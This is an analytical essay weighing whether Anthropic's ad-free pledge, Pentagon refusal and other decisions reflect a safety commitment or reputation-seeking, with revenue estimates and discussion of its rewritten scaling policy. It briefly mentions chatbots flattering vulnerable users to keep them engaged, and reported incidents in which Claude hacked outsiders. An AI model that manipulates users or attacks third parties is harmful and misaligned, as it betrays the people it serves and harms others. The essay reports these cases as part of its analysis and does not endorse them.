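Anthropic promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, no answers influenced by advertisers and no product placements they hadn't asked for. One of its two main reasons was that people tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search engine. Its analysis of anonymised conversations had found that an appreciable portion were sensitive or deeply personal. The other was that advertising would give the company a motive besides helping the user. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, a helpful assistant goes through likely causes such as stress or habits, but one paid for by advertisers might treat the remark as a chance to sell something, and the user could not easily tell which motive lay behind the advice.

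Anthropic objected even to advertisements kept separate from Claude's answers, because they would give the company an incentive to keep people in the app when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It conceded that advertisements users choose to see might avoid some of the problems with advertising, but thought that companies tend to expand advertising once their revenue targets depend on it.

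The pledge has a clause that lets Anthropic revisit the policy, and it also leaves open whether Anthropic may take a commission when Claude shops for users. Anthropic wants Claude to find, compare and buy products, and says the user must start any such exchange. Accepting a hotel's payment for a recommendation would clearly break the pledge, but a 3% fee on every room Claude books might not, although it would give Anthropic a reason to prefer expensive hotels.

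Anthropic still had the pledge on its website in mid-October 2026, with the clause about revisiting it.

### The Super Bowl campaign

Anthropic publicised the pledge with four commercials, titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation". Their tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Axios reported that in one, a man asks an AI therapist how to communicate with his mother and hears about a dating app for meeting older women. In another, a man who wants visible abdominal muscles gets a pitch for insoles to make him taller.

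Two of the commercials aired on 8 February, one before the Super Bowl kickoff and one in the first quarter. Anthropic expected them to reach about 120 million viewers, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) gives the cost only as "millions of dollars".

The commercials were obviously aimed at OpenAI, which had said on 16 January that it would test advertisements on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. Sam Altman called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", and said OpenAI would never run advertisements the way they showed. He had a point, because OpenAI planned to put advertisements at the bottom of an answer, while the assistants in the commercials switch to a sales pitch in the middle of giving advice. The commercials were satire and didn't name ChatGPT, but many viewers would have got the wrong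 idea about OpenAI's plans. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said on television that the campaign wasn't about any other company, which is hard to reconcile with the tagline.

Altman also wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", whereas OpenAI wanted to reach billions of people who can't pay for a subscription. He added that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States.

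A later forecast casts some doubt on Altman's comparison with Texas. The research firm Emarketer expected 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude in 2026 and 36.6% to use ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Texas has about 9% of the country's population, so if Texans use ChatGPT as much as other Americans do, Texan ChatGPT users are about 3.3% of US internet users, a smaller share than Claude's 5.4%. Claude was growing quickly, though, so Altman may have been right in February.

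His general point about access is stronger. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that advertising helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. Anthropic said it would keep improving the small models behind its free service and might consider cheaper plans, but it didn't promise free access on anything like that scale. The pledge may therefore disadvantage people who would accept advertisements in exchange for more free use of Claude.

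### Estimating the lost revenue

The estimate needs three numbers: what ChatGPT's advertisements earn, how many people see them, and how many people use Claude for free. OpenAI has published something close to the first, but the other two are guesses.

OpenAI's advertising reached a run rate of $1 billion in August 2026. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, one of the year's busiest days for online shopping. The $3 billion rate may not last. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that a run rate can be extrapolated from as little as one day, and that OpenAI would not say how it calculates its company-wide run rate.

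OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, and the vast majority are on the free tier, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*. Not all of them see advertisements. OpenAI listed 63 countries for advertisers in late September, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free* describes an option to remove advertisements without paying, in return for giving something else up. A reasonable assumption is that between 500 million and 1 billion people see them. That gives three values for annual income per user:

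- $2, if OpenAI earns $2 billion from 1 billion people
- $4, if it earns $2 billion from 500 million people
- $6, if it earns $3 billion from 500 million people

The Emarketer forecast is the best available guide to the size of Claude's audience. The United States has a little over 300 million internet users, so 5.4% of them is about 17 million people. Claude's audience there is about 15% as large as ChatGPT's, and if that ratio held worldwide, Claude would have about 150 million users. Both figures include paying subscribers, who would presumably see no advertisements. The table uses 15 million free users as the low estimate, 150 million as the high estimate, and 50 million as a guess in between.

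| Free Claude users | At $2 per user | At $4 per user | At $6 per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | $30 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| 50 million | $100 million | $200 million | $300 million |
| 150 million | $300 million | $600 million | $900 million |

Mowshowitz's third-quarter revenue figure for Anthropic is equivalent to about $67 billion a year. The middle estimate of $200 million is about 0.3% of that, or slightly more than one day's sales. The low and high estimates are 0.04% and 1.3%. In February, when the run rate was $14 billion, $200 million would have been 1.4%, but Claude presumably had fewer users then and OpenAI had barely begun to sell advertisements. Anthropic has therefore probably given up less revenue in 2026 than the annual figures suggest.

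Some of the assumptions make the estimate too low. Advertisers generally pay more to reach Americans than people in poorer countries, so the $2 column is too low if most of Claude's free users are American. Advertisements might also have pushed some users into paying to avoid them, as 6% of chatbot users said they would in a survey described below. People often say they will pay for something and then don't, but if even 1% of 50 million users subscribed, those 500,000 subscribers would bring in about €90 million a year at €15 a month, the price PPC Land gives for Claude's Pro plan when billed annually.

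Other considerations make the estimate too high. OpenAI has tens of thousands of advertisers and a global sales team, and a smaller service would struggle to get the same prices. Anthropic would also have had to build and staff an advertising business, and the table leaves out that expense because it shows revenue, not net cost.

The main difficulty with this evidence is that Anthropic might never have sold advertisements anyway. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, told MediaPost that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), people who use Claude through their employer for work other than coding bring in an average of just under $75 a month. At that rate, one of them brings in as much revenue as 150 to 450 people looking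 at advertisements. Anthropic might have decided that advertising was not worth the trouble, in which case it gave up almost no revenue by making the pledge.

The middle estimate is about as large as the loss Anthropic forecast from its ownership rule for Chinese customers. But that rule cut off businesses that were already paying, so it is much better evidence of a sacrifice.

### What Anthropic gained from the contrast

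Axios suggested that the choice of whether to carry advertising could become the main difference between AI brands. Early reactions favoured Anthropic. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) cites the monitoring firm Meltwater, which found that people discussed Anthropic's commercials more favourably than OpenAI's, and that much of the talk about OpenAI's own Super Bowl spot criticised its advertising plans.

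Forrester, a market research company, also polled 409 users of AI chatbots and search tools in the United States, Britain and Canada between 6 and 9 February. It found that 83% would keep using free services that introduced advertisements. The respondents belonged to an online panel that Forrester did not weight to match the population, and most could not yet have seen an advertisement in ChatGPT. Still, the result suggests that Anthropic could not count on many consumers switching to Claude. If only 1% of ChatGPT's users had switched, Claude would have gained 10 million users, a big increase. But free users cost money to serve, and only those who subscribed would have brought in revenue.

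The reward is more likely to have come from companies. A bank or a law firm that puts confidential documents into Claude wants to know that its supplier does not also sell access to users' attention. Paid business plans would probably have stayed free of advertisements anyway, so the pledge mainly reassures such customers about the kind of company they are dealing with. Forrester did not survey corporate buyers, and Anthropic has published no estimate of the business it won this way. A 0.3% increase in revenue from the pledge and the campaign together would have been enough to replace the middle estimate of lost advertising revenue.

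In the signalling model, the sacrifice F was small and the reward B was plausibly at least as large, so a reputation-seeking firm with Anthropic's customers would have made the same pledge. PPC Land reported in February that Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, also said Gemini would remain free of advertisements, although Google was putting them in the AI summaries above its search results. Forrester noted that Perplexity, a smaller AI search company, had started selling advertisements in 2024 and seemed to have suspended that business. Either company could have made its choice without any special commitment to users.

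The campaign made the pledge harder to break. The written version has an exit clause, but far more people saw the slogan, which has none. If Claude carries advertisements, competitors could replay Anthropic's commercials. Forrester still expects Anthropic to add advertisements eventually. It points out that Altman changed his mind about advertising, and that companies often use an ad-free service to grow before adding advertisements. PPC Land reports that Altman had called advertising a "last resort" before OpenAI adopted it.

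Keeping the pledge could become expensive. ChatGPT's advertising run rate doubled between August and the start of the holiday season. If annual advertising income per user reached $40 and Claude had 150 million free users, Anthropic would be giving up $6 billion a year. Refusing that much revenue would be much better evidence of its motives, especially if its other sales had stopped growing.

### Whether the pledge concerns safety

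Anthropic's announcement explains the pledge in terms of being helpful and keeping users' trust, and does not use the word "safety". Calling the pledge a sacrifice for safety therefore goes further than the company did.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping advertisements out of Claude. A company that sells advertisements earns more when people use its chatbot longer and more often, so its staff have a reason to favour versions of the model that hold people's attention. A model can do this by flattering users and agreeing with them, which could be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. Anthropic mentions the risk that models will reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable users. It also says that developers do not yet understand well how the goals they set for a model turn into specific behaviour. On this view, a company that depends on advertising could produce a manipulative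 chatbot without anyone intending to. This is similar to a common fear about much more powerful AI, that training towards a slightly wrong goal will produce a system that pursues it very well.

Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. In comments to PPC Land, she praised Anthropic for being honest about the "deeply perverse incentives" of advertising and said that the way companies pay for AI will shape the systems they build.

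OpenAI labels its advertisements, keeps users' conversations from advertisers and says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI chooses advertisements by the topic of the current conversation, not from past chats or stored memories. These rules address the biased advice shown in Anthropic's commercials, but they do not remove the incentive to keep people talking. Anthropic's prediction that advertising expands also has some early support. OpenAI said in August that it would add new formats and explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. That could mean something harmless, such as letting a user ask a shop about its stock, or something closer to what the commercials show.

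The counterargument is that keeping advertisements out of Claude has little to do with catastrophic risk. A model without advertisements is just as good at finding software flaws and just as useful to someone trying to build a weapon. The pledge doesn't delay a model's release or require any test beforehand. It protects the people who chat with Claude, but the dangers that Anthropic says justify the company's existence would mostly affect people who may never have used Claude.

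Anthropic's business model also rewards heavy use. Most of its sales are usage-based, so it earns more when Claude writes longer answers or takes more steps to finish a task. This incentive is probably weaker than the one advertising creates, because customers who pay by the token can check their bills. Flat-fee subscribers cost Anthropic more the longer they talk to Claude. But to remove every commercial reason to encourage dependence on AI, a company would have to change much more than its advertising policy.

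## Safety reputation as a commercial asset

Turning down a sale is good evidence of a company's commitment to safety only if the company gains less from appearing committed than it gives up in profit. Company accounts don't list that gain separately, and customers and recruits usually choose a company for several reasons at once. Outsiders therefore have to infer the value of a reputation for safety from surveys, market shares and staff moves.

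### What Anthropic says its customers want

Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of Claude's first customers were enterprises that wanted a model that wouldn't do anything unpredictable or make facts up. Two years later he spoke of "synergies" between Anthropic's safety work and building models that businesses like (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*). His sister Daniela, the company's president, told WIRED, "No one says, 'We want a less safe product'" (*Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*). She compared Anthropic's reports on Claude's weaknesses to a carmaker's published crash-test studies, which can alarm people at first but help sell the car.

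Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could lose business customers if it loses its "safety-focused positioning." *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. These warnings suggest that the reputation matters commercially, but they are weak evidence of how much. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing. A list that long probably includes some minor risks.

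Executives also use "safety" to mean two different things. To a bank, a safe model follows instructions, doesn't invent figures and doesn't leak confidential information. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that what matters to many customers is whether the model does what they asked. Anthropic's founders were more worried about catastrophes caused by AI.

Customers who pay for reliability can test it themselves, so Anthropic would earn that money whether or not it had refused the Pentagon or Chinese-owned firms. B includes only the extra business that comes from such refusals. For example, a bank might reason that a supplier willing to lose a military contract over its principles is also unlikely to misuse customers' data. That inference is plausible, but few buyers have said they made it. Fortune (2026) says that Anthropic's safety-first positioning has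 reassured corporate buyers, but suggests that Amodei's constant talk of AI's dangers may contribute to public distrust of the industry.

### Surveys and market share

The best-known surveys of corporate buyers come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In its 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, organizations gave these reasons for moving to a new language model:

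| Reason for moving | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | 46% |
| Price | 44% |
| Performance | 42% |
| Expanded capabilities | 41% |

Safety narrowly ranks first among the survey's reasons for buying, but that answer option also covers security. Companies worried about hackers stealing their documents would have chosen it, as would those worried about AI helping to build weapons. Respondents could evidently choose several reasons, so the survey doesn't show which one decided the purchase. People may also find it easier to tell a pollster that they care about safety than to act on that concern when a competitor offers a better model.

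For its next survey, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), Menlo questioned more than 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large companies. Menlo said in its press release, carried by BigDATAwire (2025), that "performance dictates vendor choice". Anthropic led the enterprise market with 32%, followed by OpenAI with 25%, down from 50% two years earlier, and Google with 20%. According to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, Menlo dates Anthropic's rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sped it up in February 2025. Anthropic already had a reputation for safety before June 2024, so its reputation alone can't explain why customers arrived when they did.

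Menlo has an interest in making Anthropic look successful, which makes its estimates of market share more suspect than its explanation for them. OpenAI disputed the estimates and pointed out that it had more than a million business customers, while Anthropic claimed 300,000. But Kahn also cites figures the two companies gave their investors in the summer of 2025. Anthropic reported $3.1 billion of revenue from selling direct access to its models, slightly more than OpenAI's $2.9 billion. Menlo therefore seems to have been right that Anthropic was ahead in this part of the market.

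The most direct testimony that safety wins customers comes from Salesforce, a business software company. Nick Johnston, who leads its technology partnerships, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Salesforce's venture arm has invested in Anthropic, but Johnston's account is specific, and one would expect such demand from cautious industries. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support the customers' impression. If so, the customers may have been paying for a quality Claude really had, and would have wanted that quality even from a company with no record of turning down sales.

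### Claude Code and the quality of the product

Many of Anthropic's customers came for help with programming. VentureBeat credits much of the company's growth to Claude Code. Kahn's article describes other companies that chose Claude for how well it did a particular job. The design company Figma wanted Claude to generate code for a product that builds working prototypes, and IBM liked its ability to handle old programming languages. Microsoft switched some features of Excel and PowerPoint from OpenAI's models to Claude because Claude did them better. As a major investor in OpenAI at the time, Microsoft had a financial reason to prefer OpenAI's models, so its choice is good evidence that quality mattered.

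Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, doubts that performance fully explains Anthropic's success. He uses card and invoice payments to measure what share of the businesses on Ramp pay each AI company. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that by February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI competed for businesses buying AI services for the first time, Anthropic won about 70% of the time. Kharazian considered OpenAI's Codex roughly as good as Claude Code, and it was cheaper. Anthropic was also rationing usage and turning customers away. He suggested that Claude had become "cool", and that choosing it might be a statement of identity. He noted that after OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon, the singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz both said they were using Claude.

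The dates don't support this explanation very well. OpenAI signed the agreement on 27 February, so the backlash could have affected at most the last two days of the month in which Anthropic was already winning 70% of the contests. The Super Bowl commercials ran earlier and may have helped. Benchmarks also miss qualities that programmers notice after using a tool all day, so two products with similar scores may not be equally good.

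Ramp's figures for different industries offer another test. If a reputation for caution were Anthropic's main attraction, its lead over OpenAI should be largest in industries where mistakes are most expensive. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* gives the shares for March 2026:

| Group of businesses | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Information, including software | 63% | 54% |
| Finance | 52% | 46% |
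| Professional services | 47% | 44% |
| Companies with venture capital backing | 66% | 59% |

Anthropic's largest lead was in the industry that employs the most programmers, as one would expect if customers came mainly for Claude Code. OpenAI was still ahead in every other industry Ramp tracked. Anthropic's lead in finance could partly reflect the effect Johnston described, though banks and funds also employ many programmers.

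Anthropic's third quarter is a rougher test. Its reputation for safety had not obviously worsened, yet as its models lost ground to OpenAI's, quarterly growth fell from well over 100% to the 45% that Mowshowitz reports. Any loyalty the reputation had earned was not enough to sustain the earlier growth rate once customers thought less of the product. A company as large as Anthropic was bound to slow down at some point, so the products may not explain all of the slowdown.

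### The response to the Pentagon refusal

If restraint brings in customers, the effect should have been clearest in the days after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, when millions of people heard that it had refused a powerful client on principle. Booth's *How Anthropic's AI business risk could become existential* reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app on Apple's American chart on 28 February, the day after the government moved against the company. *Anthropic's Rise* (2026), an anonymous blog post and so a weak source, adds that people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the usual rate on one day.

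Both figures describe sudden bursts of activity. An app can top a chart because many people try it in the same week, even if most of them soon stop using it. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 800 million in late 2025 to more than a billion in 2026, so it recovered whatever it lost. Most of Claude's new users were presumably on the free plan, so the surge was probably worth much more as publicity than as revenue.

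Ramp's monthly figures are more useful because businesses pay from the start. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* gives a baseline from before the dispute, and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports the month in which Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

| Month | Share of businesses paying Anthropic | Anthropic's gain that month, in percentage points | Share of businesses paying OpenAI |
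|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 2.1 | 35.8% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | 4.9 | about 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 6.3 | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 3.8 | 32.3% |

Anthropic gained 10 points in the two months after the refusal. How much of that gain came from the refusal depends on how fast Anthropic would have grown without it. At February's pace, it would have gained 9.8 points, so the refusal would have added almost nothing. But February may have been exceptional. From October to January, Anthropic gained only about 1.7 points a month, and at that pace the refusal could account for as many as 6.5 points.

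Those 6.5 points would be about 19% of Anthropic's business customers on Ramp in April. New customers usually start small. If Ramp's businesses were typical of Anthropic's customers, and the new ones spent a tenth as much as the average customer, they would have brought in about 2% of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $570 million a year at the April run rate of $30 billion. The low estimate of 0.2 points comes to less than $20 million. Even the top of this very wide range is below $750 million, the higher of the two illustrative estimates of the revenue Amodei could have expected to lose by refusing.

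Ramp's figures combine the customers Anthropic gained with those it scared off. Booth describes defence contractors dropping Claude and executives elsewhere asking whether Anthropic had become a risky supplier. Spencer Penn, who runs a company that makes software for corporate buyers, expected most enterprises to start a review immediately, with lawyers examining what the government's order required. Goodwill may therefore have brought in more customers than the net gain. But Anthropic was short of chips that spring, so some of the new customers took the place of business it would have won anyway.

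Amodei also could not have foreseen how favourably Anthropic would compare with OpenAI. OpenAI signed its own agreement a day after he refused, and much of the public anger was about that agreement. If OpenAI had refused too, or had waited until April as Google did, Anthropic's refusal would have attracted less attention. The reward he could expect on 26 February was probably smaller than the one Anthropic received, which makes it less likely that he refused to win customers.

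### Recruitment and retention

A reputation for safety may help Anthropic more in recruiting researchers than in attracting customers. Relatively few people know how to train a frontier model, and many of them have thought hard about what the technology could do. Some have named safety as their reason for joining. Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI until he resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed in August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He left about six months later.

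Anthropic does well in data on hiring and retention, although the reasons are unclear. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that studies careers through LinkedIn profiles, found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. SignalFire credited Anthropic's intellectual culture, the freedom it gives researchers and the popularity of Claude among programmers, but did not mention safety. DeepMind kept its staff almost as well, so Anthropic's retention rate alone is weak evidence about the value of its reputation.

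SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) reports that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted, as did 95% of those offered jobs in areas such as sales. If concern about safety were the main attraction, one might expect researchers to accept more often than salespeople, though good researchers also have more offers to choose from. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) warns that the leading start-ups are too small and too young for anyone to judge their retention confidently.

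Later figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, favour Anthropic even more strongly. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Fast-growing companies have high ratios partly because they hire so many people. Zeki's average growth rates since 2022, about 152% a year for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI, allow a rough correction. If Anthropic had grown at its actual rate but lost people at OpenAI's rate, its ratio would have been about 8 to 1. Growth therefore explains only a small part of the gap with OpenAI, and Anthropic's researchers did leave less often.

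Anthropic's employees had strong financial reasons to stay. The company was valued at $183 billion in late 2025 and $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026. Stock worth $1 million in late 2025 would have been worth about $8 million when trading began, before allowing for new shares. Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving because of low morale, generous cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they were listed. She does not report safety as a reason. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the year to August went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta, which has no comparable reputation for caution.

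The best evidence that employees accept less money to work at Anthropic comes from the summer of 2025, when Meta was making some researchers enormous offers. OODA Loop reports that Amodei refused to match them, saying doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. He said his employees were staying anyway. Amodei has an interest in making that claim, but Zeki's figures for the year are consistent with it.

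Even a modest effect on pay would be valuable. Anthropic had about 2,300 employees at the end of 2025. If its reputation let it pay them an average of $100,000 a year less than they would otherwise have demanded, it saved about $230 million a year. That is about as much as the revenue it expected to lose from its ownership rule. The $100,000 is a guess, but it is small compared with what companies were then paying for experienced researchers.

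Researchers who join Anthropic because of its commitment to safety can leave if they lose confidence in that commitment. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. One resignation hardly affects a company that hires so quickly, but it shows that some employees judge the company by its conduct. Such employees may become a smaller share of the staff. SignalFire (2026) found that the leading AI companies increasingly resemble large technology firms, with similar proportions of people in sales, marketing and design.

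### Reputation as something to lose

A large B makes Anthropic's decisions less informative about its motives, but a valuable reputation can also make a reputation-seeking firm behave better.

In 1981, the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler asked why a company would keep a promise about quality that no court could enforce. In their model, customers pay a trusted company more than its product costs to make. If the company secretly lowers the quality, it makes an extra profit until customers find out and stop paying the premium. Its reputation therefore works like a deposit that it forfeits if it cheats. Even a company that doesn't care about quality for its own sake will keep its promise, as long as the future premium is worth more than the profit from cheating.

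Suppose a reputation for safety earns a company $200 million of profit a year. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, that income is worth $2 billion today. Suppose also that the company could gain $500 million once by skipping some safety work, but would lose all the income from its reputation if outsiders noticed. If they were certain to notice, it would do the work. But if the chance of discovery is below one in four, the expected loss is less than $500 million and skipping the work is more profitable. Slow discovery also weakens the incentive. If the truth took three years to come out, the chance of discovery would have to be above one in three for doing the work to be more profitable.

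This discipline works best for qualities that customers observe directly. If Claude started inventing figures or leaking documents, businesses would notice within days, and most could switch to another supplier. They would also notice advertisements in Claude. They would be much less likely to find out that Anthropic had cut short an internal test or ignored a worrying result because a launch date was near. Outsiders may never learn of such a lapse unless it causes an accident or an employee reveals it, which could lower the value of that employee's own shares.

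A company with a valuable reputation also has more reason to hide its failures. Daniela Amodei's comparison with crash tests is weaker here because regulators and insurers crash cars themselves, while an AI company largely decides which of its own test results to publish. Independent inspection would strengthen the bond by making failures more likely to be discovered. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company accepts outside evaluators working inside it but refuses to slow its development unless the whole industry does.

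Outsiders must also care about what they find. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, says that the old version contained a line that could have stopped a release, and that the new one replaced it with goals on which the company grades itself. Anthropic's share of businesses on Ramp rose by nearly five percentage points that month and by more the next, and its valuation roughly quadrupled by November. The Pentagon dispute broke out at almost the same time and may have hidden some disappointment, but there is no sign that customers or investors punished Anthropic for the change. They may have agreed with Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", or they may never have valued that part of the company's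 reputation.

The size of the temptation also matters. By the earlier rough estimate, delaying all of its newest models for three months would have cost Anthropic up to $4.6 billion of gross profit in the third quarter of 2026. A $2 billion bond wouldn't deter a company from skipping such a delay, even if it were certain to be found out. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the reputation would have to earn about $1.8 billion of profit a year to deter the company. At Anthropic's gross margin, only a little over 3% of sales would have to depend on its reputation for safety.

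Concern for its reputation would restrain Anthropic least in a close race. Klein and Leffler's reasoning assumes that a company that behaves well will survive to collect its premium. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI, and tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If its leaders believed that a safety delay would put them permanently behind, they would expect to lose most of the future premium whether or not they cut corners, so fear for the company's reputation would do little to deter them from doing so.

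## Decisions in which Anthropic chose growth or money over restraint

Anthropic and its admirers picked most of the decisions examined so far because each one looks like a sacrifice. A list made that way would look good even if the company usually put money first. Suppose a committed firm gives up money in 60% of the cases where safety and profit conflict, and a reputation-seeking firm does so in 20%. Each sacrifice should triple the odds that the firm is committed, and each time the firm keeps the money, the odds should halve. Someone who starts at even odds and hears only about five sacrifices would reach 243 to 1. If the firm also kept the money in eight cases that nobody mentioned, the correct odds would be slightly worse than even.

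The percentages are illustrative, and real decisions differ in size. The other eight cases are also hard to find, because a company may publicise a launch it delayed but has no reason to announce that it considered a delay and decided against it.

### Two lists

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published nine examples of Anthropic putting growth ahead of caution. Amodei replied with a list of things Anthropic had done over the past year that were good for safety and "very costly to us commercially". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises both. Amodei's list includes the delay of Mythos, the clash with the Pentagon and the ban on Chinese-controlled customers. It also includes Anthropic's strict filters against biological misuse, its support for export controls and for SB 53, a California AI safety law, its long reports on its models, and a gift of 5%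 of stock to a public benefit fund.

The one-year window suits Amodei's case because it leaves out 2024, when Anthropic pressed California to weaken SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. The pledge on advertisements falls inside the window but is not in Mowshowitz's summary, which suggests that Amodei does not count it as a sacrifice for safety.

| Calvin's examples | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
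| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; deals for $500 billion of compute; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of compute to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that predates his call to slow down |
| The rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy; a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally | Necessary for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill that would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

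Amodei is right about the dates in his first answer, but he misses Calvin's point. A company's ordinary business shows how it weighs growth against caution when nobody is asking it to choose. Calvin selected his examples too, though, and a chip team is weak evidence of anything beyond an intention to stay in business. Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

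### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and required stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build stronger models faster than it could take the required precautions. A later version added an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

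Anthropic removed the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026, the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, the new version of the policy replaced it with regular Risk Reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier that month.

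In the new policy, Anthropic defends the change by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*), and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

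Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, gives a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One original goal was to give companies a reason to develop precautions quickly, by having them declare that they couldn't safely train models of a certain strength without them. Karnofsky now thinks developers knew too little to choose binding commitments well. Anthropic credits the old policy with some successes, including stronger safeguards on its own models and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which lawmakers in California and New York then built on. But the policy did not produce agreement on how dangerous any given model was, and governments acted slowly.

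People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. The policy always said that the company could revise it. When a critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the document. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clear conditions, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its word.

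Anthropic's remaining commitments on pausing are almost entirely statements of intent. In its public summary of its commitments, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "voluntary safety policy", and it uses a separate framework to comply with SB 53. Anthropic does promise a Risk Report every three to six months, with review by independent outsiders. These reports can embarrass the company, and in October the evaluation group METR questioned the methods of one, though it agreed that the risk was low. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic has published its reasoning, but the policy no longer names a result that would oblige Anthropic to stop.

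The rewrite is weak evidence about motive. A firm would have made the change if it had never intended to pause, or if it had sincerely come to believe that pausing alone would let careless competitors take the lead. Anthropic announced the change openly before any particular launch depended on it, which was more honest than abandoning the commitment just before a release. The rewrite is much stronger evidence about the value of Anthropic's other pledges, because the company dropped a binding commitment that its staff had publicly defended before that commitment had prevented a single launch.

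### Releasing the most capable model

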